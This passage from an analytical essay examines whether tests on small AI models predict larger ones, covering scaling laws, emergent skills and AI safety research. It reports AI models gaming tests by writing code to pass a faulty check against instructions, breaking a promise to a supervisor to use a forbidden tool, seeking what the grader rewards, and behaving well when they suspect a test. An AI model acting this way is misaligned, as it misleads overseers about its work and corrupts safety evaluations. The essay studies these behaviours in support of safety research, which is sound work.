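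Suppose small-scale tests seriously mislead people in only one large project out of a hundred, and a writer can search 200 projects for an example. The expected number of examples is 2, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − exp(−2), or 86 per cent. If tests mislead people in half of all projects, finding an example is practically certain. Finding one good example therefore raises the odds that the rate is one in two rather than one in a hundred by a factor of only about 1.2. The example can prove that a scaled-up process may add a decisive property, which is all that the second step of the argument requires, but it is almost no help in estimating how often this happens.

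The Manhattan Project also provides several examples against this argument, including the neutron measurement on a speck of plutonium, the chemists' separation process and Fermi's pile.

Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, comes closer to the third step than Thin Man does. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) begins his discussion of superintelligence in *Which Future?* with this test. He reports that the designers expected 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that the isotope lithium-7 would be inert. They discovered the mistake only in the full-scale explosion, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Nielsen adds that physicists had correctly calculated in 1946 that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. That success is only partly reassuring, because if the calculation had been wrong, nobody would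 have survived to report it.

To estimate how often small-scale tests mislead, a researcher would need a list of projects chosen without regard to how they turned out. People remember Thin Man, Castle Bravo and Yudkowsky's lost spacecraft because something went wrong.

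## Do tests on small AI systems predict what larger ones do?

Tests on small AI models predict the average error of larger ones well, but they predict specific skills much less reliably. Researchers can estimate how often these tests mislead about skills because they have a nearly unselected list of cases. The few relevant studies of misbehaviour give mixed results.

A language model is a program that continues text using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's output. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. The loss is its average prediction error. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour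 more common. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller models, that relates the loss to model size and the amount of training text.

When a small test gives a wrong prediction, the fix depends on why. If an effect appears only in large systems, developers need a larger test. If the small system came from a different process than the large one, as the first plutonium came from a cyclotron rather than a reactor, they need a sample from the same process as the large one. If the test left out a condition that the system will meet in use, they may be able to add it with little effort.

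### Forecasting the prediction error

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude as language models grow. The usual formula is

loss = E + A / pᵃ + B / dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training text. Researchers fit the other quantities to results from small models. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text increases. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the training text became.

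Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how small the models can be. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of a model with 268 million, about eight times the largest in the fit. The prediction was accurate, but only after a long search for good training settings, such as how much each step changes the parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models require a long search because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The search is practical because training one model with a billion parameters takes as much computation as training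 65,536 models with 4 million.

Results from small models have already misled developers about how to build large ones. Kaplan's group concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that early language models had received too little training. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to choices of method, including tuning, that distort small-scale results more than large-scale ones. The problem was that researchers had prepared the small models differently from the large ones, not that the models were too small to follow a scaling law.

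Going much further than a factor of eight is risky even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to separate sets of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the floor. Two invented curves show why this matters:

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Loss = 1 + 2/p^0.3 | Loss = 1.5 + 1.5/p^0.464 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 2.59 |
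| 4 | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

Between sizes 1 and 8, the curves differ by at most about 1.5 per cent, which a little noise would hide. At size 1,000, the second curve predicts 25 per cent more error than the first.

The same problem arose when the researchers compared two ways of arranging a model's layers, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their runs, on models of up to 134 million parameters, favoured the design that developers now use. But when they gave each design its own floor, the formula predicted that the rejected design would eventually do better. They chose between the two forecasts partly by judgment, already knowing which design the field had accepted.

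### Forecasting particular skills

Developers care less about the average loss than about what a model can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size score no better than chance and larger ones do well. If abilities appear this suddenly, tests on small models do not predict them.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose that a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right:

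| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Skill at each step improves steadily, but the score for the whole task stays near zero and then climbs. The weakest of these models would probably fail all of a hundred attempts, so a tester could easily conclude that it had no skill. Scoring each step separately would show the steady improvement.

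This explanation settled only part of the dispute, because later researchers found tasks where the jump remained even when they were scored in other ways. It is also only limited reassurance about safety, because a harmful plan that requires ten steps works only if all ten succeed.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that another team had used to study scaling. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, results were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, jumped, got worse, or changed direction.

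The other team had not selected the tasks for their irregular results, but with a sample of 46, the 39 per cent is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, even if the tasks are typical. Small tests do not necessarily mislead developers badly on the other 61 per cent, because a noisy task may still improve on average and "no trend" may reflect a poor experiment. But irregular results are far too common, at least for language-model skills, to assume that small tests mislead only one time in a hundred.

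The reasons for the irregularity varied. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models lacked the scale to show a trend. Their losses covered too narrow a range, and a trend emerged in models that covered a wider one. On CommonsenseQA, results moved up and down in one project and followed a clean law in another. Differences in procedure are the more likely cause there, because the projects differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. On one task, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed the ranking of two collections of training text.

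### One training run, early and late

Developers can sometimes extrapolate the results of reinforcement learning as well. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen, 2026) reports a method that uses a short early part of a training run to calculate how the whole run would change the model's parameters. It made training up to two and a half times as fast and kept more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. The method works within a single run, where the training process stays the same. A forecast that accurate could still miss a rare kind of misbehaviour that hardly affects the average score.

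In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trait in OpenAI's o3 model. They call it reward-seeking, meaning that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot easily detect it, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

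The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and another authority, such as the users, preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then tended to write in the style its grader supposedly liked, the grader had more influence on the model than the other authority did.

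They did this with four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at successive stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training. They trained 36 altered copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader's influence rose from the early to the late checkpoints. Results changed relatively little in comparisons between other authorities, such as users and company leaders. This suggests that training had not simply made the model more responsive to instructions in general.

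A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Belief: grader rewards finishing the task | Belief: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

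If a developer had tested only models that believed the grader rewarded honesty, promise-breaking would have fallen from 24 to 9 per cent, and further training would have seemed to make the model more honest. Tests of models with the opposite belief showed that the late model's honesty depended much more than the early model's on what it expected the grader to reward. The first test would have missed this because it didn't include a conflict between the grader and the developers.

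The checkpoints come from the same run, so model size cannot explain the change. The likely cause is more of the same training, just as longer neutron exposure produced more Pu-240. The early checkpoint already showed some of the trait. With about 300 attempts in each condition, its gap of 16 points is roughly four times the standard error. That gap would have justified further tests, but no one could have predicted from it alone that it would reach 78 points.

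The method only partly succeeded on models whose answer the researchers knew in advance. They trained one model to favour graders, another to favour company leaders and a third to favour users. The measurements identified the first two correctly, but on three of four sets of tasks the third still appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. This result weakens the absolute figures more than the trend, because a constant bias towards the grader could not by itself produce a rise between checkpoints. The trend was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but uncertain on two other main sets of tasks, including one built from realistic programming work.

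The blogger vigji then tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in their training and in other ways, so this does not refute the finding on o3, but it is evidence against assuming that RL always makes a model more reward-seeking.

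### How training spreads a trait that nobody rewarded

RL can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly, if answers with that trait happen to score better. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

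Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If the trait and the reward are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the trait does not spread.

Suppose that one answer in a thousand includes reasoning about the grader, and that such answers earn 20 per cent more reward than the rest. If each round of training makes answers more or less common in proportion to their reward, the odds of the trait grow by a factor of 1.2 a round:

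| Rounds of training | Share of answers with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 3.7% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 60 | 98% |

These numbers are invented, and real training is less regular, but they show how a trait can be almost undetectable early in a run and dominant at the end even though the process has not changed. Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation against language models in training and found that it closely matched the measured changes.

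Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offer a related theory in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. It is meant to help developers identify and remove the pressure behind a bad trait. They tested it on several RL set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

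An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, explains the reasoning with a simplified mathematical model. Thinking about what the grader wants may help on every task, while a trick suited to one task helps only on that task, so each new kind of task strengthens the general strategy a little everywhere. In this model, even a very rare tendency to think about the grader can become dominant if the training is varied enough. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that skill at a task does not help an AI that also thinks about the grader. A commenter objected that thinking about the grader has a downside, and that training might not favour it if the AI still needed the ordinary skill for every task.

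If the theory is right, tests on small models with narrow training would miss reward-seeking because those models are trained differently from the leading ones. Developers could then vary the training of small models to see whether the trait appears. An accurate long-range forecast would be harder because the Price equation gives the change in the trait at only one stage of training, and the trait's advantage may shrink later as other answers improve. Physicists extrapolating from the Clinton reactor to Hanford, by contrast, could rely on a nearly constant probability of neutron capture.

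Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, gives an example of a condition that a small test can miss. Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes drift into strange or apparently meaningless language, which makes it harder for people to check the reasoning. In Koller's experiments, this happened when reinforcement learning taught tasks that the original model could not already do. A small test on easier tasks would therefore look reassuring however long it ran. Koller also proves that developers cannot limit the drift without limiting the reward the model can expect, so keeping the reasoning readable may reduce performance somewhat.

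### Cheating among AI agents

The clearest case of a missing condition comes from teams of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests that checked the program was faulty. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed the test, or it could cheat by writing code specially to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

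| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Shared record with only honest work | 4% |
| Shared record with a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Shared record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The model had the same parameters and the same rule against cheating in each situation. Testing a thousand more agents on their own would have given a more precise figure for lone agents but would not have revealed the 94 per cent. The last row shows that testing safeguards separately can mislead. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then consulted the record cheated anyway.

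A test with a single agent could have exposed this behaviour. Agents in new teams cheated more than lone agents even before there was any work to copy, and Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team agents' instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence. A tester could have added the sentence, or a file containing an accepted cheat, to a single-agent test with almost no effort.

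Team size may matter in another way, by giving a rare first cheat more chances to occur. In one experiment, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated with an empty record. If every agent cheated independently at that rate, the chance of at least one cheat in a team would be

1 − (157/159)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.96, or 96 per cent.

In separate experiments with networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheat. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later, although the record did not mark any work as accepted.

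The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, however, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The figures show how strongly agents respond to an accepted cheat, but not how often they cheat in ordinary use.

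### Better behaviour and safety findings that carried over

More capable models do not always behave worse. Claude Opus 5.5, an advanced model from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had an accepted cheat to copy. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in the older GPT-4.1, but only from 17 to 58 per cent in GPT-5.6 Terra. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training. The ranking may also depend on the task. Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

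Some safety findings carry over from one model to another in direction but not in strength. Højmark and colleagues also measured reward-seeking in models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding choice, this training raised the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Someone who had studied only gpt-oss-120b would have expected a much larger effect in Kimi K2.5.

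The same happened with a method for making models behave better. OpenAI had found that RL rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improves results on a wide range of safety tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the core result on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, using new training situations because OpenAI had not published its data. The model improved in subject areas outside its training and became harder to push into bad behaviour by asking it to play a harmful character. The gains were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, which would be a difference in process. They also suspect that newer models had less room to improve, which would mean that the test had little left to measure.

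This supports using small models to develop safety methods, but it is only indirect evidence that the methods will work on larger ones, because Samyani and Jozdien started from a result OpenAI had already obtained. A stronger test would use a small model to predict the size of the effect in a much larger one, and then measure it.

### Tests that get harder to trust

A larger model may also respond differently to the test. OpenAI reports that more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation, and that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of safety evaluations. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 faced a choice between what its grader wanted and what its users wanted. It concluded that the choice was a test and wrote the code the users wanted. Its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do if it didn't suspect a test.

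This is one reason the researchers changed the model's beliefs through training documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the instructions. They looked for signs that the altered models doubted the new beliefs and found no clear cases. The method makes recognition less likely, but training on thousands of false documents also changes the model, so the altered copy is not quite the system developers want to assess.

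Apollo Research used to concentrate on testing current models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. It now gives priority to research on how scheming arises because, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". That is a fair description of a test that lacks the condition under which a future model would misbehave. It is too sweeping as a general claim, because small models predict the loss of larger ones well, and the early o3 checkpoint gave some warning of the later one's behavior.
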